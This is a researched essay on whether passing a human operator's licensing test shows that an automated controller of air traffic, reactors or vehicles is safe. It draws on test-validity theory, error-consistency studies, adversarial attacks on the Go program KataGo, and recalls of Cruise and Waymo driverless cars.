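An assessment consists of three half-hour runs. Instructors and an assessor grade a program as they would a trainee, but only on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Controlling means directing each aircraft through the sector with well-timed turns, climbs and descents. Planning means spotting future conflicts and preparing for them, and coordination means delivering aircraft to the neighbouring sector at the agreed height.

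Carvell and colleagues tested two programs, neither of which is a language model. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying the training materials. Falcon uses optimisation. It represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, and repeatedly adjusts them to search for a safe, efficient set of routes.

In January 2025, the assessor found Hawk unsatisfactory in all four competencies and Falcon unsatisfactory in all but coordination. Falcon's developers had made the agreed exit heights a fixed requirement of its calculations, so it always tried to meet them. Falcon did less well in controlling, where its efficient routes looked less like the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach. Hawk's team used the assessor's comments to revise its rules so that, for example, it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft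 into position sooner. When Hawk took the test again in August 2025, it was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination but failed because it was still unsatisfactory in safety.

Neither program let any aircraft get too close together, so both would have had a perfect safety record if the researchers had counted only losses of separation. The assessor failed them because they sometimes relied on everything going as predicted. Hawk's report listed one unsafe instruction and six occasions when Hawk had not ensured separation but had left aircraft on paths that happened to stay clear of one another. Ensuring separation means giving instructions that will keep two aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or the controller can't give any more instructions.

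A simulator that records only outcomes would miss this weakness unless it ran long enough for something to go wrong. Human instructors could see it in an hour and a half of traffic because they were judging the method. An automated test could also judge the method by rerunning each situation with different winds and slower pilots. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller, Mallard, with this kind of check built in. Mallard simulates every plan under different conditions before acting on it, including a 15-minute loss of contact with the aircraft, and accepts the plan only if the aircraft stay apart in every simulation.

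Mallard is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes, which makes the problem much simpler. It has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and UK controllers have reviewed its decisions with the researchers. Kent and colleagues have not yet fully evaluated it.

Hawk's improvement between January and August is encouraging, but it may overstate how much better the program would do on unfamiliar traffic. Carvell and colleagues describe only three assessment exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones again after its developers had read detailed comments on its first attempt. A developer can respond to a comment by writing a rule that fixes one mistake, without giving the program the broader skill that a trainee might learn from the same comment.

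The grades also depend somewhat on who gives them. When several instructors graded the same runs, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The instructors were about as consistent when grading programs as when grading trainees, so the programs' unfamiliar way of controlling traffic does not seem to have made them harder to grade consistently.

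### What the programs did not have to do

Carvell and colleagues left out much of the human course. Because the programs don't speak to pilots, they never have to notice that a pilot has misheard an instruction. Trainees can radio only one aircraft at a time and have to decide which message is most urgent, whereas BluebirdDT lets a program instruct several aircraft at once.

The simulator also does some of a trainee's work. It updates the flight strips, which are controllers' records of each aircraft and the instructions they have given it. It fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so a program only has to meet them, while a trainee may have to negotiate a change. Programs don't need to confirm the identity of an arriving aircraft or deal with one that isn't transmitting its position and height. The researchers can also switch off the wind if a program can't cope with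 it. The framework leaves out the written and oral examinations.

Some of these omissions would matter little if a machine replaced a controller. A program that sends instructions digitally doesn't need a clear speaking voice, and software can update its own records. Others would matter whoever did the job, because aircraft equipment fails and pilots misunderstand instructions, and a controller has to notice both. Carvell and colleagues plan to add more procedures to the simulator, and they expect that working out what human factors should mean for a machine will be a critical part of their future work.

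### Moving the control rods of a simulated reactor

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) had SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, control the power of a simulated reactor. The model received the reactor's current power and a target, and it output six numbers that set where, when and how fast each of two groups of control rods should move. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in lowers the power. KOMODO, a simulator of a pressurised water reactor, then carried out the command and calculated the final power. The main measure of success was whether the final power came within 5% of the target.

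The model succeeded in 36.9% of 2,000 test runs after training on 1,000 simulated examples, 83.9% after training on 10,000, and 97.4% after training on 100,000. The version trained on 100,000 examples came within 1% of the target in 92% of runs and never missed by more than 10%. For comparison, Lee and colleagues tested a simple formula that moves the rods in proportion to the change required, which succeeded in 40.7% of runs. A more careful version, with separate settings for different kinds of change, succeeded in 75.8%. They acknowledge that modern reactor controllers are better than either formula, so the study doesn't show that a language model would improve on what plants could already use.

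Almost all the failures of the best version came when it moved both groups of rods at the same time. It did this in 75 runs and succeeded in only 23. It succeeded in every run that called for a power change of 10% or more, so the failures must all have been in smaller adjustments. Lee and colleagues compare the model to an experienced operator who uses both groups only when necessary, but the model may sometimes have used an unreliable method for a change that it could have made by moving one group.

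In these runs, the rods always started in the same positions. Lee and colleagues trained another version on two starting arrangements, and it succeeded in 99.6% of runs from the usual one and 90.3% from the other. When they varied the time of the final power measurement, success fell to 83.4%.

The task is very different from an operator's simulator test. The model gives a single command and gets no feedback, so it can't correct a mistake, whereas an operator watches the reactor respond and can adjust or stop. Someone else also sets the model's target, so it doesn't have to decide whether changing the power is a good idea. Operators in the simulator test have to work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it. Lee and colleagues did not test equipment faults or faulty sensors, and the training data did not include a plant's technical specifications. They present the model as a possible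 component in a system with other safeguards, not as a safety solution on its own.

The nearest equivalent in a reactor operator's training is one of the five control manipulations that a candidate must complete before the licensing examination. A candidate who has completed all five still has to take the operating test.

### How much of the licensing path machines have tried

None of these systems has completed a human operator's licensing path, and none has attempted most of it. For reactors, Hwang and colleagues gave Gemma only the generic fundamentals exam papers, not a site-specific written examination or any part of the operating test. Lee and colleagues tested one kind of reactor control action outside any examination. For the grid, EPRI wrote its own questions.

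Convenience probably explains some of this. The old GFE papers are public and a computer can mark them quickly. A reactor operator's simulator test, however, needs a simulator that matches a particular plant, trained examiners and a crew to work with the candidate. Researchers would also have to decide how a machine should take part in that crew. Project Bluebird got as far as it did because NATS runs the controllers' college and could supply the exercises, the instructors and the trainees' records.

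Different systems have also tried different parts of the path. Gemma answered questions about reactors but did not operate one, while SmolLM2 moved the rods without having to show that it understood the plant. Hawk directed aircraft but took none of the written or oral examinations. A human operator has to pass both the written and practical tests, partly because the job requires using the knowledge while working the controls. Developers could combine the programs, but the separate results would not show whether the combined system could do both at once.

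Hawk has come closest to passing a practical test that human operators take, but a trainee with its August 2025 grades would have failed the basic course, which is only the first stage of a controller's training.

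## Does a pass show the same thing about a machine as about a person?

No machine has passed everything a human operator must pass, but one might later, and a regulator would then have to decide what the pass meant. An operator's examination covers a small part of the job, and examiners infer from it how well the candidate would do the rest. Validity is how well a test score supports that inference for a given kind of test-taker. Even if a person and a machine gave identical answers, the inference could be sound for the person and doubtful for the machine.

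### From a sample of questions to a whole job

The NRC explains the reasoning behind its examinations in an appendix to its standards. It started with an analysis of reactor operators' work by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which had listed nearly 800 tasks and more than 28,000 separate items of knowledge and ability. The institute made the list to help plants design their training, so many of the items were too specific or too elementary for an examination. The NRC kept the items that operators need to run a plant safely and dropped any that only helped them run it efficiently. Licensed operators and NRC examiners then rated each remaining item for its importance to safety.

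No examination could cover the whole catalogue, so question writers sample it, following a plan that sets how many questions come from each part. The federal regulation, reproduced on FindLaw, requires "a representative selection of questions". If the sample is representative, examiners can assume that a candidate who gets 85% of it right knows roughly 85% of the material they didn't ask about. The NRC calls this a "validity inference".

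So far, the reasoning also works for a machine. A machine that gets 85% of a random sample right should get about 85% of the other questions the writers could have drawn from the same catalogue. But the NRC uses the score to help judge how safely someone will run a plant, including in situations the written procedures don't address, where it thinks operators without a solid grounding may perform badly. To predict actions from answers, examiners rely on what they know about people, and this knowledge also shapes the questions.

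The NRC's sample questions about cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form at a pump's inlet and collapse as the pressure rises, vary in difficulty. The simplest asks for a description of cavitation. A harder one asks for a possible cause, and the answer is partly closing the valve on the pump's suction side. In the hardest, an operator hears a noise like marbles rattling inside a pump and sees the discharge pressure fluctuating, and the candidate has to say what is wrong. The NRC prefers the harder kind because candidates need the basic knowledge to answer it and have to reason as they would at work. That is probably true of most people, but a language model that had read enough maintenance manuals might connect rattling marbles with cavitation without being able to work out what was happening in the pump.

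Question writers also set the difficulty based on how people perform. They aim for questions that 70 to 90% of candidates will get right, so that the 80% pass mark separates qualified from unqualified candidates. To estimate that percentage, they imagine themselves as novices and consider how past candidates did on similar questions.

Exam writers try to avoid questions that are too easy. One NRC example of a poor question asks which water level in the reactor starts a particular set of cooling pumps. Every operator should know this, so the answer wouldn't help an examiner tell a good candidate from a bad one. Leaving such questions out makes sense for human candidates, but it means the exam tests least in the areas where people are most reliable. A machine with a gap in one of those areas could pass without anyone noticing the gap. Driving tests leave out flooded roads and fallen power lines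 for much the same reason, as Sivak and Schoettle observed.

The NRC is also wary of questions that candidates have seen before. Candidates who know the question bank may study only that, so examiners can infer much less about their wider knowledge. Developers can exploit a known test more thoroughly than a student can. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how they could look at the tasks in human intelligence tests, solve them in the abstract and write the solutions into a program. Developers don't have to do this by hand with a language model, because it can train on the whole bank.

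Even for human candidates, the NRC doesn't assume that an examination based on the work at existing reactors will suit the new designs licensed under Part 53. If a new plant design is reason enough to reconsider the examination, using an automated system as the operator should be too.

### What a driving licence takes for granted

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) that people overlook an important part of the driving test. Besides taking written, eye and road tests, a candidate shows a birth certificate to prove that he or she is a human being of, say, 16. A 12-year-old who drove perfectly on the day still wouldn't get a licence. Koopman treats being a 16-year-old human as evidence of abilities that the examiner never checks, such as coping with ambiguity, thinking about consequences,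 becoming more careful when a situation is hard to predict, and finding something reasonable to do when the unexpected happens.

The other parts of the test also rely on abilities that people already have. An eye test mostly checks whether a driver has the right glasses, because anyone who can see a cyclist will recognise one and have some idea what the cyclist might do next. People who know the rules of the road usually also know when to break one, for example by crossing a double yellow line to get round a broken-down truck. And an ordinary road test doesn't include a burst tyre or a brake failure. Koopman says it is unclear how anyone could establish that a car has the judgement of even a 16-year-old. He would expect a self-driving car to be able to pass a driving test, but he wouldn't accept the pass as proof of safety. He would also want evidence that its developers had engineered it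 properly, as aircraft makers must.

The argument requires only that licensing authorities rely on something besides the test, and that they can't assume a machine has it. This holds even though age is a crude measure of maturity and many 16-year-olds drive badly. Koopman's claim that machine learning is "notoriously bad" at recognising when it is out of its element is easier to dispute, because it dates from 2020 and newer systems may be better, which researchers can test.

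Examiners have to assume less in a reactor operator's test than in a driving test, because the reactor test includes equipment failures. But a candidate faces only a handful of faults, and examiners still have to assume that whatever got the candidate through those will help with others.

### Misunderstandings that people don't have

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) express a similar concern mathematically in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a few questions are enough to show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, and a well-designed test can catch all of them.

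They represent someone's understanding of a concept as a rule, *f*, that sorts every possible example into valid or invalid. The correct rule is *f\**. The set *F*ₕ contains every rule a person might actually follow, including *f\** and the usual mistaken ones. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions for which *f\** is the only rule in *F*ₕ that gives all the correct answers.

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the lines should have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner could then test understanding with two poems, a real haiku and a three-line poem with the wrong number of syllables. The first group would reject the real haiku, and the second would accept the other poem. Anyone who judges both correctly must understand haiku, even though the examiner has asked about only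 two poems.

Now suppose a machine counts syllables correctly except in poems that contain a foreign place name. It will pass if neither test poem contains one, but it will misjudge poems that do. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. The machine's rule agrees with *f\** on every question in the keystone set but differs from it on some question outside the set.

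"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that tests written for people are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This is slightly too strong. The paper proves that a keystone set, a set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand the concept, also works for models if the set of rules that models might follow, *F*ₗ, is the same as the set for people, *F*ₕ. But a test could also work for a machine with entirely new misunderstandings, provided that each of them led to at least one wrong answer. This is difficult to ensure in practice because examiners have had generations to learn how people go wrong, and nobody has a comparable list for machines.

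### How often models fail to use what they can define

To find out whether potemkins occur in practice, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can define a concept clearly has usually understood it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested how well each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly, by asking it to classify examples, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

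| Task | Average share wrong | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% (guessing would give 50%) | 24% | 33% |
| Generate | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

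Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models gave consistent answers. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query to classify what it had produced. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In another experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had got right, answered them, sometimes deliberately incorrectly, and then graded the answers. The models gave the wrong grade about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average, so a model can be very consistent on one check and poor on another.

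A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out a serious weakness in these results. The researchers never gave people the same tasks. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and plenty of people could describe a Shakespearean sonnet accurately but fail to write one in iambic pentameter. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how much more often models make them than people do.

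The post also criticises the researchers for doubling their error rates, which makes the results look worse. They doubled the classification rates so that a score of 1 would mean no better than guessing, and so reported an actual error rate of about 28% as 0.55. The post wrongly halves the figures for generation and editing as well, which the researchers hadn't doubled. Its author still regards the study as some evidence that language models generalise badly, and doubts that people would make as many errors as the models, even on the halved figures.

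### Newer models

Most of the models in that study date from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. Several studies from 2026 look for similar gaps in newer models, but none repeats the original experiment.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) provides the best evidence that some of the gaps can close. Two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, had to judge whether given answers met a specification and also list the acceptable answers themselves. On a task about strings of text, without the ability to reason at length before answering, both models scored 0.93 to 0.96 out of 1 at judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. When the researchers switched reasoning on, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 and its gap almost disappeared, while the gap for Opus 4.8 fell to about 0.04. A regulator would therefore have to test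 a model with the same settings the model would use in operation.

*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested models on tasks in the video game Minecraft that required them to discover something and then use it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 21 to 26% of attempts without help, and in 59 to 64% with help identifying and discovering what they needed to know. The paper attributes all the remaining failures to difficulty applying knowledge. That may be too simple, because an agent can fail a long task for other reasons.

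*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models identified what a character in a story knew with how well they answered questions about the character's behaviour that depended on it. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the behaviour questions correctly. On another benchmark, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and the researchers could recover part of the lost performance. How well a model applies what it has identified seems to depend heavily on the task, so good results on one kind of problem are weak evidence about another.

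Test writers can misjudge how a machine will go wrong. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each by deleting an important phrase or replacing words. They expected models to accept nearly all the correct definitions but miss many of the false ones. Instead, the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting correct ones, and most of them tended to look for faults or even invent them. Some of the standard's definitions may deserve criticism, so some of these rejections may have been justified. But if Ejaz and colleagues had tested only the false definitions, which they expected to be harder, most of the models would have scored high partly because they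 tended to reject definitions whether or not they were correct.

### Scores calibrated on people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that the problem affects human tests in general. A heart rate monitor on a robot arm might read zero, but that wouldn't mean the robot was dead. They compare test scores to this reading because test designers choose questions and interpret scores using data from a particular group of people, and the interpretation may not hold outside that group. For the same reason, nobody would use the SAT, an American college entrance test, to assess young children.

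Psychologists have a standard condition for comparing scores between groups, called measurement invariance. It requires that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability that the test is supposed to measure, and g for the group. In words, two test-takers with the same ability should have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a person and a machine are equally good at diagnosing faults, but the machine scores 95% and the person 80% because the machine recalls pump settings better. The test then doesn't satisfy the condition, and a pass mark that works for people would be too low for machines.

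Sühr and colleagues mainly object to claims that language models have human traits such as intelligence or personality. An operator's licence doesn't depend on such a claim, so a regulator could reply that it only cares whether high scorers operate safely. That's a reasonable reply, because a score could predict safe operation by a machine even if it measured something different in people. But the regulator would need evidence that the score does predict this, and data about human operators wouldn't provide it.

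Sühr and colleagues accept that tests can be good at ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. The ranking may be enough for developers who want to know which of two models is better. But a licensing examination has a fixed pass mark, so accuracy matters. The rankings are also stable only among models trained on the same data, so a machine that beats people on one test may not beat them on a related one.

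### How much should a pass raise confidence?

The value of a pass depends on how often unsafe candidates pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of 1,000 candidates are safe and that 95% of the safe ones pass the test. Before the test, each candidate has an 80% chance of being safe.

| | If 10% of unsafe candidates pass | If 90% of unsafe candidates pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe candidates who pass | 760 | 760 |
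| Unsafe candidates who pass | 20 | 180 |
| Chance that a candidate who passes is safe | 97% | 81% |
| Chance that a candidate who fails is safe | 18% | 67% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The test is very informative in the first case, but in the second a pass raises confidence by only about one percentage point, and even a candidate who fails is probably safe. Yet safe candidates do equally well in both cases, so an examiner who knew only their results couldn't tell the two apart.

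An operator's test may catch unsafe people more reliably than unsafe machines if people's misunderstandings are predictable, examiners have designed the test to catch them, and machines fail in ways the questions don't cover. The potemkin experiments are a reason to suspect this, but nobody has measured how often an unsafe machine would pass an operator's test.

More tests of the same kind would help less than one might expect. If a candidate passed ten tests like the one in the second case, and the results were independent, the chance that it was safe would rise only to about 87%. About 40% of safe candidates would fail at least one of the ten. In practice, the results wouldn't be independent, because a machine whose weakness isn't covered by one version of the test will probably pass the next version too.

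### Human examinations are imperfect as well

Someone who thinks a pass is enough can reply that nobody has proved that the test works for people either. The NRC's standards define predictive validity as a test's ability to forecast later performance, but the agency doesn't rely on evidence of it to justify its examinations. It argues that the questions cover the right material at the right difficulty, and gives no figures on whether operators with higher scores make fewer mistakes at work. The 80% pass mark reflects the judgement of the people who write and review the questions.

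It would be unfair to demand proof of a machine's safety when people have never had to provide any, but the NRC has reasons besides the test result to trust a person who passes. Thousands of people have passed its examinations and gone on to run reactors, so it has had many chances to notice if those who passed often turned out to be dangerous. A new candidate is similar to them in most ways that matter and has had similar training. The first machine to pass would have no such predecessors, though later machines might if regulators kept good records of how earlier ones performed under supervision.

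The reply also weakens the argument it is meant to defend. If examination scores are weak predictors of how well people do the job, society's confidence in human operators must rest mainly on such things as their training, their colleagues and the plant's automatic protection. A machine with the same score would then match people on the least important part of licensing.

### Would a broad enough practical test close the gap?

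Another reply is that the problem lies with written questions. A machine may be able to define cavitation but not deal with it, so an examiner could simulate cavitation in a pump and see how the machine responds. If the test covered enough of the job, the examiner would have little left to infer about whether the machine could do it.

This is the better of the two replies because a practical test has candidates perform an action rather than describe it, and many of the models in these studies went wrong in going from description to performance. It also lets examiners see how a candidate works, which is how instructors found the flaws in Hawk's air traffic control.

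A broader test may still not be enough, though. Mancoridis and colleagues made their keystone harder by requiring a model to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly. They then checked whether models that passed could answer ten more questions about using the same concept. The longer tests brought only modest improvements. Classifying examples is far simpler than running a plant, so a simulator test might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few more successes will rule out a machine's misunderstandings.

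A simulator test also covers only a sample of the faults an operator could face. When a person handles an unfamiliar fault well, examiners can reasonably infer a general ability to improvise, but a machine might have learned to handle that particular fault and little else. Examiners could check by varying the scenario, which they could do far more thoroughly with a machine than with a person. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change one detail of a question, such as the order of the answers, and see exactly how the same model responds. They can also control what a model is trained on before a test, which would be impossible with people. In a simulator, examiners could change the failed pump, the order of the alarms or the wording of a procedure, then rerun the scenario with a copy of the machine that had no memory of the first attempt.

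A test designed to expose machines' weaknesses could show much more about a machine than the present operating test would. To design it, examiners would have to study how machines go wrong, as they have long done with people, and choose scenarios accordingly. It would then no longer be the human operator's test, and passing it would be more than the sufficiency claim requires.

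## Do automated systems fail in the ways that people do?

The value of a pass depends partly on whether automated systems fail in the ways that examiners have learned to look for in people. This also matters after the test, because people designed control rooms and their working practices with human mistakes in mind.

People get tired, lose attention, skip steps and misread displays. Many of these errors are slips by someone who knows what to do. Crews and written procedures are meant to catch them, and a colleague is unlikely to make the same slip at the same moment. A second copy of the same program would be a poor substitute for a colleague, because it would probably make the same mistake when given the same readings.

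Learned systems, which get their behaviour from training on examples, can be consistently wrong, change their answers after a trivial change in the input, and repeat the same error wherever they run. People do some of this too, so experiments are needed to show how much the two differ.

### Confident errors and small changes

An operator who hesitates or changes their mind gives colleagues a warning. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examines whether inconsistency gives a similar warning about GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked the models questions in several versions, for example rephrased or with the options reordered. Inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong. But 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%) came with highly consistent answers, so someone who trusted the models whenever they were consistent would have missed most of their errors. For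 these errors, the model usually chose the same wrong answer again, about 69% of the time after a paraphrase and every time after the options were reordered.

Small changes to a question can mislead people as well as language models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both on everyday problems, such as whether a soup gets hotter or colder, and replaced single words. The replacements made both more accurate on some problems and less accurate on others. People tended to repeat their errors when asked the same questions later, so inattention and guessing can't fully explain those errors. The models' errors were also very similar to one another.

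### Measuring whether people and machines err on the same items

Two test-takers with the same score may have made completely different mistakes. Researchers measure the overlap with a statistic called error consistency, or κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two test-takers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, warns against using raw agreement because two accurate observers will agree on nearly everything even if their mistakes are unrelated. If these two test-takers agreed on 95% of items, κ, which measures agreement beyond the expected level, would be about 0.47, and half of each one's errors would be on items that the other also got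 wrong.

*LAION-C* (2025) gives κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 for vision models compared with people, and concludes that the two still behave very differently. The highest possible value is 1, but people don't get close to that with one another either. In the data that *More Accurate, Less Human* uses, ten people identified objects from silhouettes, and κ between two of them averaged 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. The two studies used different images, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but part of the gap between a model and a person is ordinary variation between people.

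People and recent models seem to find the same problems hard when the problems are posed in words. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares them on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People answered 79% correctly overall, 85% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved, and 49% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed. Across all the problems, the correlation between the models' accuracy and people's was 0.67.

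For a regulator, this means that an examiner's sense of which questions are hard may carry over to reasoning models better than the potemkin experiments suggest. But a human supervisor may be little help with the problems a model gets wrong, because people did about as well on those as they would have by guessing.

### A weakness that ordinary play did not reveal

A study of typical problems can easily miss a rare failure that no competent person would share. A clear example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained another program specifically to beat KataGo. Human amateurs easily beat this second program, but it defeats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late.

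The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that barely searched ahead. KataGo normally searches possible continuations before it moves, which should help it detect a trap. But the adversary still won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by training the program on positions from games like these. The original adversary then won only 118 of 2,000 games against a retrained version that did almost no searching, and none of 400 when that version made 600 search steps per move. But after further training, the adversary learned to beat the retrained program too.

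KataGo's developer added more positions to its training in February 2024. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the updated program, even when KataGo made 65,536 search steps per move. The extra training had not eliminated the weakness, but the win rate was lower than the first adversary's, and the researchers think the training may have reduced the range of attacks that work.

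The adversary in Go was searching for a weakness, as saboteurs and hackers do. Go is a harsh test in that respect, because equipment faults aren't deliberate, but an accident can still produce a strange combination of conditions. For licensing, it matters more that KataGo could have beaten thousands of strong human players without anyone discovering the problem. An examiner who judged it by its results against people would have had every reason to pass it, and all copies would have had the same weakness.

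### When every copy fails at once

A common-cause failure occurs when several units fail at once for the same reason. Suppose an unusual disturbance hits a hundred power plants on the same day, and each plant's operator has a 1% chance of mishandling it. The operators could be people who make mistakes independently, or copies of one program that all respond the same way.

| | Independent operators | Identical copies |
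|---|---|---|
| Average number of plants that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no plant fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all hundred fail | Practically zero | 1% |

Suppose a hundred plants each have a 1% chance of failing, and are run either by independent operators or by identical copies of one automated system that all fail together. A regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference, since both arrangements average one failure. The identical copies usually do better, because they have no failures 99% of the time, while the independent operators have at least one failure 63% of the time. But when the copies do fail, all hundred plants are lost at once, and a grid that can normally cope with losing one plant could not cope with that.

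The example exaggerates the contrast. Human operators share training, procedures and equipment, so their errors aren't fully independent. Copies of a program don't always act alike, because readings differ from plant to plant. The example also depends on the disturbance reaching all the plants at about the same time. If it reached one plant a month before the others, the developer might be able to correct every copy before it happened again, which would be much quicker than retraining a hundred crews.

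### What diversity can restore

A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring different systems at different plants. Suppose four developers each supply 25 of the hundred plants, and each system has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all hundred plants fail drops from 1% to one in 100 million. However, the chance that at least 25 fail together rises from 1% to about 4%, because any of four systems could now fail. The average number of failed plants is still one. Using different systems is worthwhile if the grid can survive losing a quarter of its plants but not all of them.

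Another option is to put two different systems in every plant and shut the plant down safely if they disagree. If each system fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they will fail together one time in 10,000. If κ between them is 0.5, they will fail together about one time in 200. That is half the failure rate of a single system, but about 50 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

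Language models seem to share many errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models that made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme items. Errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families. A utility that bought its second system from another company might therefore gain less independence than it expected.

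*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports a similar result for 32 models on three sets of language questions. All 32 disagreed with the human answer on 38 questions in one set, eight in another and four in the third. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions in each set would have been far below one. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the models share a particular flaw, since some questions may be harder than others. For a regulator, the cause matters less than the result, because if two systems both fail on the hardest cases, neither can back up the other on those cases.

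In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence. The comparison included only 12 questions that both sides got wrong, and the result wasn't statistically significant, so it adds little to the larger studies.

Systems that work by different methods, like the air traffic programs Hawk and Falcon, may have less in common than two language models do. But using different methods can't correct a mistake in the specification that every developer received, or make up for an event missing from everyone's training data.

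### The Cruise collision

These problems also arise outside experiments, including in driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, but after hitting her it misclassified the collision as a side impact. It therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her along the road (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

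Cruise recalled the software a month later. According to *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the fault affected 950 vehicles and could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise told the regulator that a car with the updated software would have stayed still. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise, this was partly because state officials said the company had not told them about the dragging.

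The two drivers failed in very different ways. Fleeing the scene is a familiar human offence, and the law has penalties to deter it. The Cruise car's error would be bizarre in a person, because someone who had just hit a pedestrian wouldn't need to classify the impact before realising it was dangerous to drive on. An ordinary driving test doesn't check what a candidate does after hitting someone.

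### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas and many other places must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping for these buses and then driving on too soon.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles with the software had the defect. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

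Human drivers would not all pick up the same bad habit in the same month. Waymo could also send every car a correction, and finished doing so on 17 November. But most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after that date, and in November 2026 the agency opened an investigation into whether the correction had worked. Waymo told Reuters that its cars had received no citations around school buses since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

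At least one of the later incidents involved a human error. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed it, four of them before the assistant answered.

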